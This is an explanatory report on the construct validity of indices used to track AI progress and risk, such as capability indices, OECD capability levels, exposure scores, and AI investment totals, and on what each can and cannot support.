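# Construct validity of the indices used to track AI progress and risk

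## What the indices are and what construct validity means

An AI index is a single number that combines many observations, such as test scores, sums of money or counts of papers, to describe a model, a company or a country. Governments, forecasters and AI companies use indices to track a technology whose most important properties nobody can observe directly. For example, people have to infer a model's capability from the number of questions it answers correctly. Psychologists, who face the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, call such a property a construct. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting a measure as a measure of its construct.

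In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to judge whether a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had crossed the company's risk threshold for automating AI research. Part of the evidence was the model's score on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of a public index called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic reported a score of 161.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00, in the model's system card, the report on testing and risks that accompanies a release. Under the company's policy, the threshold is crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The index is evidence about the second condition. Mythos 5.1 scored above the long-run trend line, but by about the same margin as the company's other recent top models, and Anthropic took this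 to mean that progress had not sped up any further. It concluded that the model stayed below the threshold.

Anthropic also looked at internal measures of research speed, many of which it keeps secret. In judging whether the model could replace staff, it gave most weight to their experience of working with it. But recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's older automated tests of research skill, and the company did not run those tests this time, so it relied more on the index. Not all outsiders accept this reasoning. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the general procedure as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," and disputes the same verdict on the next model in the series.

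Getting from the score of 161.98 to the verdict requires assumptions that readers of the number rarely see. The tests behind the score have to reflect whatever makes a model useful in AI research. A point gained near 160 also has to represent about as much improvement as a point gained near 130, or the slope of the trend line doesn't measure the speed of improvement.

### Five kinds of indicator

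The AECI is a capability index, which combines an AI model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes the ECI for anyone to use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has its own Intelligence Index, built from nine evaluations, and shows the result beside price and speed, where customers choosing a model can compare them. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page gives a score of 65. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model can complete. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks, as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

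Investment totals add up the money that goes into AI. Stanford University's yearly AI Index report publishes these totals by country, and officials quote them when comparing their country with its rivals. Revenue and spending may also come to determine which developers are regulated. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a proposal from Anthropic for rules that would bind only developers who train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

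Counts of publications and patents are the oldest of these indicators. Statisticians used them to describe science and industry long before anyone applied them to AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes counts of AI papers by country on its AI Policy Observatory, a website for AI policymakers. Country rankings, such as Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, combine these counts with figures on money, skills, computing equipment and laws. Politicians cite their country's place in these rankings in speeches and strategy papers.

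Indicators of risk and safety are the newest and the least settled. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. Anthropic offers these measures to the public, outside evaluators and governments.

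### Where the idea of construct validity comes from

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association was working out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman, came up with the idea of construct validity, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set it out in full in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

Psychologists already had methods for easier cases. A college that wants to predict its students' grades can test applicants, wait for their grades and compute the correlation between scores and grades. Cronbach and Meehl call this a criterion-oriented study. The criterion is an observable outcome outside the test. A study checks predictive validity if it collects the criterion later, and concurrent validity if it collects it at about the same time as the test. If a test is supposed to cover a known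 field, such as a school syllabus, psychologists can also check its content validity, which is whether its questions are a fair sample of that field. Neither method is enough for a property like intelligence, the capability of an AI model or the AI strength of a country, because no single outcome or list of questions can establish how much of the property a person, model or country has.

For these cases Cronbach and Meehl proposed that the investigator first write down what the construct should rise and fall with, which groups should differ on it, and what should change it. They called these expected relations a nomological network. The investigator then uses the measure to test each expectation. When an expectation fails, either the measure is poor or the theory of the construct is wrong, and only further work can show which.

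How much evidence one needs depends on what one wants to claim. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. One might infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. This is a claim about a criterion, since anyone can set the questions and mark the answers. The Olympiad score may be good evidence for it, because the two kinds of problem are fairly similar. One might also infer that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. This is a claim about a construct that includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and the Olympiad score is very little evidence of these.

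The psychologist Samuel Messick took this idea further. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that construct validity is the only kind of validity, and that criterion studies, content checks and other methods provide evidence for it. Salaudeen and colleagues prefer to keep the kinds separate, because a narrow claim may need only some of them. This disagreement over terms matters less for judging an AI index than two other points Messick made. The first is that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none" (Messick, 1990, *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*), and new findings can raise or lower it over time. The second is that validity applies to how a score is interpreted and used, so nobody can validate an index once for every purpose. A capability index may be good enough for choosing a chatbot but too weak to show whether research has sped up.

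### Two ways for a measure to fail

Messick also named the two general ways a measure goes wrong, and one test can easily have both problems. A measure can leave out part of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation, as when a school mathematics test has no geometry. It can also pick up something other than the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance, as when the test's questions are in such difficult English that weak readers fail them.

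AI measures supply examples of each. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a language model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Loss does not depend on the second stage, in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. As a measure of what the finished model can do, it therefore leaves out a large part of the construct. Benchmark scores can have the opposite fault. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and part of its score then reflects preparation for the test. Epoch AI warns that its index may overestimate some models for this reason.

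Adding benchmarks can fill a gap in coverage, but it doesn't correct for tuning if developers also tune their models for the new benchmarks.

### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence for construct validity mostly takes the form of correlations that ought to be high and correlations that ought to be low.

Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. For example, two capability indices, built by different organisations from different benchmarks, rank the same models in nearly the same order. Such agreement is stronger evidence the more the indices differ. The AECI is based on the ECI and uses the same statistical method, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with an index that shares neither tests nor method.

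Discriminant evidence shows that a measure is not strongly related to things the construct is supposed to be distinct from. For a safety score, this means showing that it does not simply rank models by their general capability. People who build indices tend to look for agreement with related measures and forget this check, but measures can agree closely because they all reflect the same irrelevant factor.

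Criterion evidence shows that index scores are related to an outcome outside the index. An example would be finding that models with higher scores identify the causes of more of the software faults that a company's engineers had to fix. Decision-makers usually care most about this kind of evidence, but it is hard to collect because somebody has to observe the real work.

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, write the first two as conditions that a measure passes or fails. Let m be the measure, Z a related quantity and W a quantity that should be distinct. The investigator chooses thresholds c and d and requires that

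corr(m, Z) ≥ c and |corr(m, W)| ≤ d.

If c is 0.7 and d is 0.3, a new capability index that correlates at 0.85 with an established one passes the convergent test by 0.15. If it also correlates at 0.6 with the length of the models' answers, which should have little to do with capability, it fails the discriminant test by 0.3. Dell and Rambachan recommend publishing these margins for every condition, so that readers can see which ones a measure only just meets and how other thresholds would change the result. They add a third condition for groups that ought to differ. For instance, a developer's largest model should score well above its smallest.

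All of this requires judgment, because the thresholds need reasons from theory or earlier research, and Z and W might themselves be poor measures. Checking them against further measures, and those against others, would never end. Dell and Rambachan advise relying on a few well-measured relations, at least some of them from well-accepted measures obtained by a different method, rather than on many doubtful ones.

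### Reflective and formative measures

The correlations to expect among an index's indicators depend on how the indicators relate to the construct. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the indicators. *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* (Millimet and Paloyo, 2026) gives the example of financial literacy. A person who understands money answers more questions about it correctly, apart from luck and effort. In a formative measure, the indicators together make up the construct. A household's wealth, for example, is the sum of its house, savings and car, not a hidden trait that produces them.

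For the reflective case Millimet and Paloyo write each indicator as

z_j = x* + u_j,

where x* is the construct and u_j is everything else that affects indicator j. If these other influences are unrelated to the construct and to one another, then x* is all that two indicators have in common, and with equally noisy indicators their correlation is

var(x*) / (var(x*) + var(u)).

If the construct has a variance of 4 and the noise in each indicator has a variance of 1, any two indicators correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. If the noise variance is 12, the correlation falls to 4/16, or 0.25. A good reflective measure should therefore have highly correlated indicators, and indicators that do not correlate at all cannot reflect a single construct under this model.

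A formative index is a weighted sum of indicators, x* = λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + …, and the indicators need not be correlated. For example, an index may define a country's AI strength to include both its computer scientists and its data centres, even though a country may have many of the first and few of the second. A correlation of zero between the two would not be a defect. A very high correlation would be a problem, because the second indicator would add hardly any information and the index would count nearly the same thing twice.

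Reflective indicators are interchangeable, so losing one of twenty makes the estimate a little noisier, whereas removing data centres from a formative index of national strength changes what "strength" means. Error in a reflective measure comes from the noise u_j, while error in a formative one comes from wrong weights or missing parts.

People usually read a benchmark index as reflective. Epoch AI, for example, compares the ECI to an IQ test and describes it as capturing a broad underlying capability that is useful across many tasks. Country rankings, by contrast, are formative. The way an index is calculated doesn't determine which kind it is. Somebody could treat the nine evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index as nine sorts of work that a customer needs, and their average would then be a formative summary that requires no underlying capability. High correlations between an index's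 components don't prove that it is reflective either. Rich countries have more data centres and more computer scientists because wealth pays for both, so the two would be highly correlated even in a formative index.

### What the numbers allow one to calculate

Even a valid index supports only some kinds of arithmetic. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by which comparisons are meaningful, and a footrace illustrates the three scales that matter here. Three runners start at 10:00 and finish at 10:40, 10:41 and 11:20. Their places, first, second and third, form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the gaps between them, here one minute and 39 minutes. The clock times form an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios are not, so it makes no sense to call 11:20 a multiple of 10:40. The running times of 40, 41 and 80 minutes form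 a ratio scale, because zero minutes means no time, so we can say that the last runner took twice as long as the winner.

Country ranks and letter grades for safety are ordinal, so anyone who averages an A and a C into a B is assuming that A is as far from B as B is from C. Epoch AI intends the ECI as an interval scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Percentage comparisons of ECI scores are meaningless, however, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. If it had assigned 30 and 50 instead, every difference between models would be the same, but GPT-5's score would be 67% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instead of 15% higher.

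Sums of money and counts of patents are on ratio scales, so two thousand patents are twice as many as one thousand. But a country with twice as many patents does not necessarily have twice the inventive strength, which is the construct the count is meant to measure. The count may support only a guess about which country is ahead.

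## Deciding what the index must measure, and for whom

The first step in building an index is to write down what question it should answer, who will use the answer and what decision depends on it. Benchmark scores, patent counts and investment figures are easy to download, and people who start from them tend to measure whatever the data cover and name it afterwards. A written question gives the builder a reason to reject irrelevant data, and sometimes to abandon the index.

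If an index is meant to help a hospital choose one of three models by March to summarise patients' notes, its designers can work out which models to test, on what texts, and what kind of scale the result needs. They can't work these out from a purpose as vague as "to track AI progress".

### Five questions and what they require

| Question | A user and a decision | What the measure needs | What would mislead the user |
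|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better now? | A hospital choosing a model | The right order on the hospital's own tasks | An average over unrelated tasks |
| How fast is progress? | A forecaster judging whether research has sped up | An interval scale | Percentage scores read as equal steps |
| Has a model reached a dangerous ability? | A safety team deciding on a release | An absolute threshold tied to a criterion | A rank |
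| When will AI do a given job? | An education ministry planning courses | A link from scores to the tasks in the job | A trend line alone |
| Which country leads? | A government setting its research budget | An agreed definition of leading | A ranking built on someone else's definition |

To pick the best model, the hospital only needs to know how the models rank. If they score 60, 70 and 90, squaring the scores changes the gaps between them but not which model the hospital picks. The ranking must hold for the hospital's own work, though, and a model that leads on mathematics problems may not lead on patients' notes. If the best model costs three times as much as the next, the hospital also needs to know how much better it is.

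An index of the speed of progress must get the size of the gaps between models right. Suppose the best model answers 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly in the first year, 75% in the second and 90% in the third. The gains are 25 points and then 15, so progress seems to have slowed. But the ratio of right answers to wrong ones went from 1 to 3 to 9. A plot of that ratio shows progress speeding up, and a plot of its logarithm is a straight line. All three scales put the models in the same order, and nobody can tell from these scores alone which scale has equal steps. The index's builder needs a reason from theory or outside evidence to prefer one.

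A safety team needs to know whether a model has reached a dangerous ability. Comparing it with other models doesn't settle this, because the best of ten may be harmless, or all ten may be dangerous. The team needs one point on the scale where something changes outside the test. For example, it might find that beginners fail at a hazardous laboratory procedure when they work with models that score below 70, and often succeed with those that score above it. The rest of the scale can be crude, just as a driving test has to separate safe drivers from unsafe ones but needn't rank racing drivers. Companies' safety policies contain thresholds of this kind, but a general capability index usually has no such point.

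Forecasting when AI will be able to do a job requires both a trend and the score at which a model can do that job. If an index stands at 160 and rises by 15 points a year, and the job requires 175, the forecast is one year. If the required score could be anything from 160 to 190, the forecast is anywhere between now and two years, however accurate the trend line. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers a way to narrow that range. It introduces 18 scales, each with written rules for rating a task's demands on one dimension. People or a language model can apply the rules to a benchmark question or to a new task. The scales have no upper limit, so they don't saturate as models improve.

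People disagree about what it means for a country to lead in AI. It could mean having the most computing power, the best research per head or the widest use of AI in ordinary firms. The OECD (2026) built its OECD.AI Index to measure national AI capabilities and progress in carrying out the OECD's recommendation on AI policy. Two of the index's five components are the policy environment and international co-operation. The index suits a ministry that wants to check its policies against the recommendation. An official who wants to know whether the United States or China is ahead cannot use it, because, as *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes, China is not among the 38 countries with published scores.

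### When several users share one number

Suppose a tester scores two models on coding, writing and laboratory biology. Model P gets 90, 80 and 40, and model Q gets 60, 70 and 80, so both average 70. The average is useful to a reader who wants a rough idea of the models' general level. A software company that relies on it might pick either model, though P scores 30 points higher on coding. A biosecurity team that relies on it would treat the models alike, though Q's score in laboratory biology is above the team's danger threshold of 75 and P's is far below it. Publishing the three scores beside the average would serve all of these readers.

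Real indices also pass from one user to another over time. In 2023, researchers estimated the percentage of each occupation's tasks that a language model could assist with, which economists call exposure. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe how these scores became central to the debate on the future of work. They argue that the scores measure something different from what many policy questions require, and that the gap has widened as people have used the scores in later years and other places.

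One of those questions is whom to help. Manning and Aguirre, in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), counted 37.1 million US workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. They then built a second index to measure how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs. Of these 37.1 million, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Only 6.1 million workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, had both high exposure and low capacity to adapt. A government that allocated retraining money by exposure alone would spend most of it on people who are comparatively able to cope without it.

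### Inputs, outputs and impacts

Exposure also does not measure job losses. People who compile statistics on research and development separate inputs (the resources an activity uses), outputs (what it produces) and impacts (the changes that follow for other people). If a government spends $100 million on AI for hospitals, the money is an input, forty new diagnostic tools are outputs, and earlier detection of cancer is an impact. The figures for money and tools would still be impressive even if thirty-eight of the tools never left the laboratory.

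Input measures show how much effort someone is making, and they usually move first, which makes them attractive to forecasters. Output measures show what that effort produced, and dividing outputs by inputs gives a measure of efficiency. Only impact measures can show whether patients or workers are better off, but they arrive last and are the hardest to attribute to AI. Whether a quantity is an input or an output can depend on the organization. For example, a model's capability is an output for the company that trained the model and an input for a hospital that buys it.

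Adoption comes between capability and impact. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative US survey to measure which workers use generative AI and for which tasks. Exposure scores accounted for some, but far from all, of the differences in use between occupations. In most of the occupations and tasks where people used AI, fewer than half of the workers did. Even where workers use AI, their employer may not profit or cut staff. *Workers' exposure to AI*, a review of exposure measures, warns that they capture what is technically possible to automate but do not show whether automation is profitable, raises productivity or changes employment.

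### The OECD AI Capability Indicators

The OECD decided what question its AI capability measure should answer before building it, as recommended. Its project *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* studies which human abilities AI and robots will still be unable to match in the coming decades, and what education people will therefore need. A minister of education can't answer these questions from benchmark scores. As the OECD's *From PISA to AI* points out, hardly anyone can tell what a score of 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark implies for the economy.

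The OECD defined its construct as AI's performance on the abilities that people use at work. It preferred abilities to tasks because a modern economy contains thousands of tasks, most of which mix several abilities, and because human abilities stay fairly stable while AI changes. Over five years, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped develop scales for nine abilities, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The OECD published a beta version of the scales in June 2025. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability.

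Experts assign a level by comparing the written description of each level with tests, competition results and studies of individual systems. They look for the highest level that AI reaches reliably, and use their own judgement where tests are missing, as for much of social interaction and creativity. In vision, for example, a level 3 system copes with modest changes in lighting and in the appearance of objects, while a level 4 system copes with large changes and improves from its own feedback. The OECD's experts knew of a few systems with some level 4 abilities, but judged them too unreliable and rated vision at level 3. They also rated language, creativity, and knowledge, learning and memory at level 3. They rated social interaction, problem solving, metacognition and critical thinking, manipulation, and robotic intelligence at level 2. These ratings describe the best systems of November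 2024.

The language rating was borderline. Language models of the time had most of the abilities in the level 3 description, but they reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn as they went. The experts still gave them a 3, because the chapter with the ratings requires only "most aspects" of a level. But the chapter on method says a system at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. Under that stricter rule, language would have been a 2.

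A level also doesn't describe any single system. Creativity is at level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, while language models were typically at 2. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both reach level 2 in social interaction, although a school would get very different things from buying one or the other. GPT-4o reaches that level through its memory for social information, and AIBO through its body and basic perception.

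The design has advantages for its intended users. A minister can read a level description without knowing any benchmarks. The indicators cover abilities that have no good tests, which helps researchers see what tests to write. Reporting nine ratings instead of one total also keeps strength in one ability from obscuring weakness in another.

The OECD's scales have only five levels, so a technology can improve a great deal before its rating changes. The levels are also ordinal, and a 3 in one ability need not equal a 3 in another. For example, language models' tendency to make up facts disappears at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge already appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD accepts that it may have to harmonise the scales. All nine ratings are 2 or 3 partly because the experts described past achievements in the lower levels and unsolved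 problems in the upper ones, so the ratings don't show that AI in 2024 was halfway to human ability.

The OECD has been slow to update its ratings. It planned a first update for early 2026 that would include reasoning models such as o3. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, open for comments that February, still described a beta version, and by June the project's page listed no new ratings. The 2024 levels do not show what AI can do in late 2026. The International AI Safety Report, another expert assessment, also had trouble keeping up. Its leaders explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had begun to publish shorter updates between editions.

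The ratings also depend on who the judges are, and the OECD says that many researchers may disagree with the ratings. A similar exercise gives an idea of how much. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far AI could automate various work tasks. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.539, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so they disagreed 46% as much as they would have by rating at random. They disagreed this much even though they were qualified and the tasks with widely differing ratings received extra reviews.

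These weaknesses matter more when someone calculates with the levels. The OECD tentatively judges that adapting lessons to pupils' needs requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI's 2024 ratings fall short by 2, 3 and 2 levels respectively, or 7 in total. Adding the gaps assumes that a missing level in language is equal to a missing level in social interaction, which ordinal scales don't justify.

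In May 2026 the OECD used comparisons of this kind to build a Capability Gap Index for occupations. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports a gap of 0.8 for office and administrative work, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services. It also reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities advanced by one level, high exposure would extend to computing, finance and parts of management. Because one level makes that much difference, a borderline decision like the one on language has large consequences.

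The article opens with the claim that many clerical workers face the risk of displacement "now", although it later adds that the index measures potential exposure. In December 2026 the OECD's *The employment impact of AI* reported on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries. The surveys did not point to widespread displacement. Few firms said that AI had played a major role in cutting staff, though the risk seemed larger for early-career and low-skilled workers. The two OECD results are compatible because the gap index measures what AI could do, while the surveys cover what employers have done.

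### A checklist for any index

1. Who will use the number, and for what decision?
2. What is the construct, and did the builder define it before choosing the data?
3. Does the decision need an order, equal steps, a threshold, a link to particular tasks or an agreed definition? Does the index provide it?
4. Do the indicators measure inputs, outputs or impacts, and which of these is the question about?
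5. Does the index cover the models, countries or abilities that the user has to decide about?
6. What date do the data describe, and what has changed since?
7. Where did the builder rely on judgement, and how closely did the judges agree?
8. What value of the index would change the decision? If no value would, the user doesn't need the index.

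## Counting the money spent on AI

Money is the most commonly quoted input to AI. Published totals for worldwide AI investment in 2025 include $259 billion, $345 billion and $582 billion. By October 2026, five American companies had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. All of these figures may be accurate, because they cover different companies and kinds of payment. Much of the $3 trillion will not be paid for years.

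### How statisticians define research spending

Governments had the same trouble with research budgets long before AI attracted much money. The *Frascati Manual* goes back to June 1963, when the OECD met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how surveys should measure research and experimental development (R&D). The seventh edition, *Frascati Manual 2015* (OECD, 2015), defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of existing knowledge.

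To count as research and development, an activity must meet all of five criteria. It must be novel, which for a company means seeking findings that its industry doesn't already use, so reverse engineering a rival's product doesn't count. It must be creative, not a routine change. Its outcome, cost or duration must be uncertain at the start. The work must be systematic, with a plan, a budget and records. The results must be transferable or reproducible, so somebody has to write them down, even if the company keeps them secret.

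A software project counts as research and development only if finishing it depends on a scientific or technological advance. Creating a more efficient algorithm with new techniques qualifies, but building a business application with known tools does not, and customising a product for a client usually doesn't. Patent applications, market research and marketing belong to innovation, a wider category that covers everything a firm does to bring a new product to market.

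AI companies' spending is hard to classify because they often use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. The manual's rule for pilot plants covers a similar case. Running a pilot plant counts as R&D as long as the main purpose is to gain experience and engineering data, even if the operator sells the output. Once the plant becomes an ordinary commercial unit, its costs no longer count. Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion in a year: $350 million on experiments and on training with untested methods, $400 million on answering customers' queries, $150 million on marketing and $100 million on adapting its model for clients. The company could describe the full $1 billion as investment in AI, but only the $350 million is R&D. It might report somewhat more R&D if it can relabel some of its other spending to get tax relief.

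Spending on equipment counts as R&D only when the spender uses the equipment for research. A cloud company that builds a data centre and rents it out is making an ordinary capital investment. A lab that rents those machines for experiments reports the rent as R&D. If the lab bought the machines for research, it would report their full price as capital spending on R&D in the year of purchase, separately from salaries and rent. It would leave out depreciation in later years, because including it would count the same machines twice.

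National accounts use the word "investment" in yet another sense. Since 2008 the international standard has treated R&D as investment because it leaves a stock of knowledge behind. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI training a model on Amazon's cloud. The bill counts as investment, although OpenAI acquires no equipment. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, while a car maker's subscription counts as a cost of making cars, so it doesn't directly add to gross domestic product (GDP).

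Statisticians also have to decide whom to ask. If a ministry gives a company $10 million for research, and the company pays a university $4 million to do part of it, their reported outlays of $10 million, $10 million and $4 million add up to $24 million for $10 million of research. R&D surveys avoid this by counting the research each organization does itself, here $6 million at the company and $4 million at the university, and asking where the money came from. Funders' figures are still useful because government budgets come out sooner than survey results, but a ministry may not know when recipients spent its money or what they spent it on.

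The OECD notes that AI investment still lacks a standard definition as a separate asset and overlaps with computer equipment, software and R&D.

### What the AI totals include

The best-known totals are in the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The report uses investment data from the firm Quid. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses data from another firm, Preqin. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy add up the capital spending that large technology companies report. Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026) reports Bloomberg's total for what such companies have promised to spend.

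| Figure | Who counts | What it includes | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, private investment: $344.7bn in 2025 | AI firms with over $1.5m of funding since 2013 | Venture capital and private equity | Transfer to a company |
| Stanford HAI, corporate investment: $581.7bn in 2025 | AI firms in Quid's database | The above, plus acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings | Transfers, many only between owners |
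| OECD, venture capital: $258.7bn in 2025 | Firms with AI labels or keywords in their descriptions | Venture capital, without mergers or resold shares | Transfer to a company |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, capital spending: over $275bn in January–September 2025 | Eight large technology companies | Buildings, servers and other equipment, for any purpose | Use of resources |
| Stanciuc, commitments: over $3tn in October 2026 | Five large technology companies | Future leases and orders | Promise |

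Acquisitions account for $214 billion of Stanford's corporate total. When OpenAI bought the hardware start-up IO for $6.5 billion, the payment went to IO's owners and did not necessarily increase anyone's research. Google hired key staff from the start-up Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license its technology. This had much the same effect as an acquisition, but a licence fee fits none of Quid's four categories. The OECD excludes mergers and sales of existing shares because, according to its method note *Preqin data*, such money passes from one investor to another and does not finance the start-up.

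Even when investors buy new shares, the company may keep the money for years before spending it. A few deals also account for much of the totals. If Quid counted all of OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025, that round makes up 12% of the year's private investment.

Stanford's and the OECD's figures differ most for companies that make generative AI, which produces text, images or code. For 2025, Stanford puts private investment in these companies at $170.9 billion, and the OECD puts their venture capital at $35.3 billion. OpenAI's round alone exceeds the OECD's figure, so the OECD's data must place at least part of it in another category or year, or omit it. Keywords may be one reason for the gap, because the OECD finds generative AI firms by searching company descriptions for terms such as "chat gpt", "stable diffusion" and "style transfer", and its note does not list "large language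 model". Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026), which charts Quid's series, warns that sorting by keyword can misclassify some firms in that series too.

The two sources also show different trends. Stanford counts more than twice as much private investment in 2025 as in any earlier year, while the OECD reports that venture capital for AI fell by half after 2021 and has only just returned to its 2021 level of $257.3 billion. The country figures do not match either. The OECD mentions three deals with British AI firms that came to $6.7 billion in 2025, but Stanford's total for the whole United Kingdom is $5.9 billion.

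A share also depends on its denominator. GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments* reports that the data firm PitchBook counted $512 billion of venture deals in 2025, of which AI made up 52.7%, or about $270 billion. That is within 5% of the OECD's figure for AI, but the OECD counts only $427 billion of venture capital in total, so it puts AI's share at 61%.

For comparisons between countries, the largest omission is internal and public spending. Stanford HAI reports 23 times as much private investment in the United States as in China, but cautions that the data exclude Chinese government guidance funds. These state-initiated investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private investment Quid has recorded in China since 2013. In the same report, Stanford HAI compares $20.4 billion in American public contracts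 and grants for research and services over twelve years with $285.9 billion in private investment, mostly share purchases, in a single year.

Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, estimated AI investment in the European Union. They started with official statistics on all investment and used patents and education data to estimate what share of each category went to AI. *What gets measured gets managed*, an OECD article on the results, gives a total of about €257 billion for 2023, with a range from €220 billion to €294 billion depending on the assumptions. Skills make up 41% of the total and R&D 13%. This method includes the internal spending that deal databases miss, but a small change in an assumed share moves the total by billions.

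The choice between these methods changes how far ahead a country appears to be. The United States leads the United Kingdom by 48 to 1 in Stanford's figures for private investment and by 14 to 1 in the OECD's figures for venture capital. *Measuring AI investment* puts AI R&D at about €90 billion in the United States and €10 billion in the United Kingdom, a ratio of 9 to 1.

### Capital spending and commitments

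Capital spending tracks the use of resources more closely than funding rounds do, since the company receives buildings and machines for its money. But cloud companies don't report AI spending separately from spending on ordinary web hosting and storage. Carpinelli and colleagues quote Alphabet's statement that the majority of its planned $75 billion for 2025 would go to servers and data centres. If "majority" means anything from 51% to 90%, the amount is between $38 billion and $68 billion, and some of it would still serve purposes other than AI.

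Official construction statistics leave out much of the money spent on AI. American data centre construction had reached an annual pace of $85 billion by October 2026, but this Census Bureau figure covers only the buildings (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). A modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, and Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the rack itself accounts for two thirds of this. The United States also imports most of its servers. In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment added more than one percentage point to the growth of American demand, but about 0.3 points to GDP growth once the economists subtracted imports.

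Commitments are further from actual resource use, because suppliers have not yet delivered anything. Bloomberg's count includes $1.3 trillion for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion for other orders. A company that signed a 30-year lease for $30 billion and ordered $30 billion of chips for next year would have committed $60 billion, but it would spend $31 billion next year and $1 billion in each of the following 29 years. Alphabet's commitments are nearly eight times what they were a year earlier, but this does not mean they will provide eight times as much computing.

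The count also includes consumer hardware at Meta and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the same count, notes that the count omits existing leases and debt, and that Microsoft's order figures date from the end of June. Bloomberg's July count of $2.4 trillion excluded Oracle, so the rise to $3 trillion reflects both new commitments and the addition of Oracle.

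Announcements are an even looser measure of spending. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in their Stargate data centre project by 2029. Headlines can report only the upper figure, and an index that records it would include $400 billion that may never be spent.

### Counting the same money twice

AI companies invest in their own customers and suppliers, so adding their payments together can inflate a total even when every payment is real. For example, a chipmaker might buy $10 billion of an AI lab's shares. The lab then pays a cloud company $10 billion for computing, and the cloud company buys $8 billion of chips from the chipmaker. Adding up the investment, cloud contract and chip sales gives $28 billion, but the lab used only $10 billion of computing. The share purchase paid for that computing, and if the chips wear out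 in providing it, the price of the computing already includes the cost of the chips.

National accountants would leave out the shares, which are a change of ownership. If the lab used the computing for research and everything happened in one country within a year, GDP would rise by $18 billion, because both the chips and the research count as investment. Net domestic product, which subtracts the $8 billion of worn-out chips, would rise by $10 billion. An index builder who has only company announcements can do something similar by counting only one stage of the chain, such as payments for computing.

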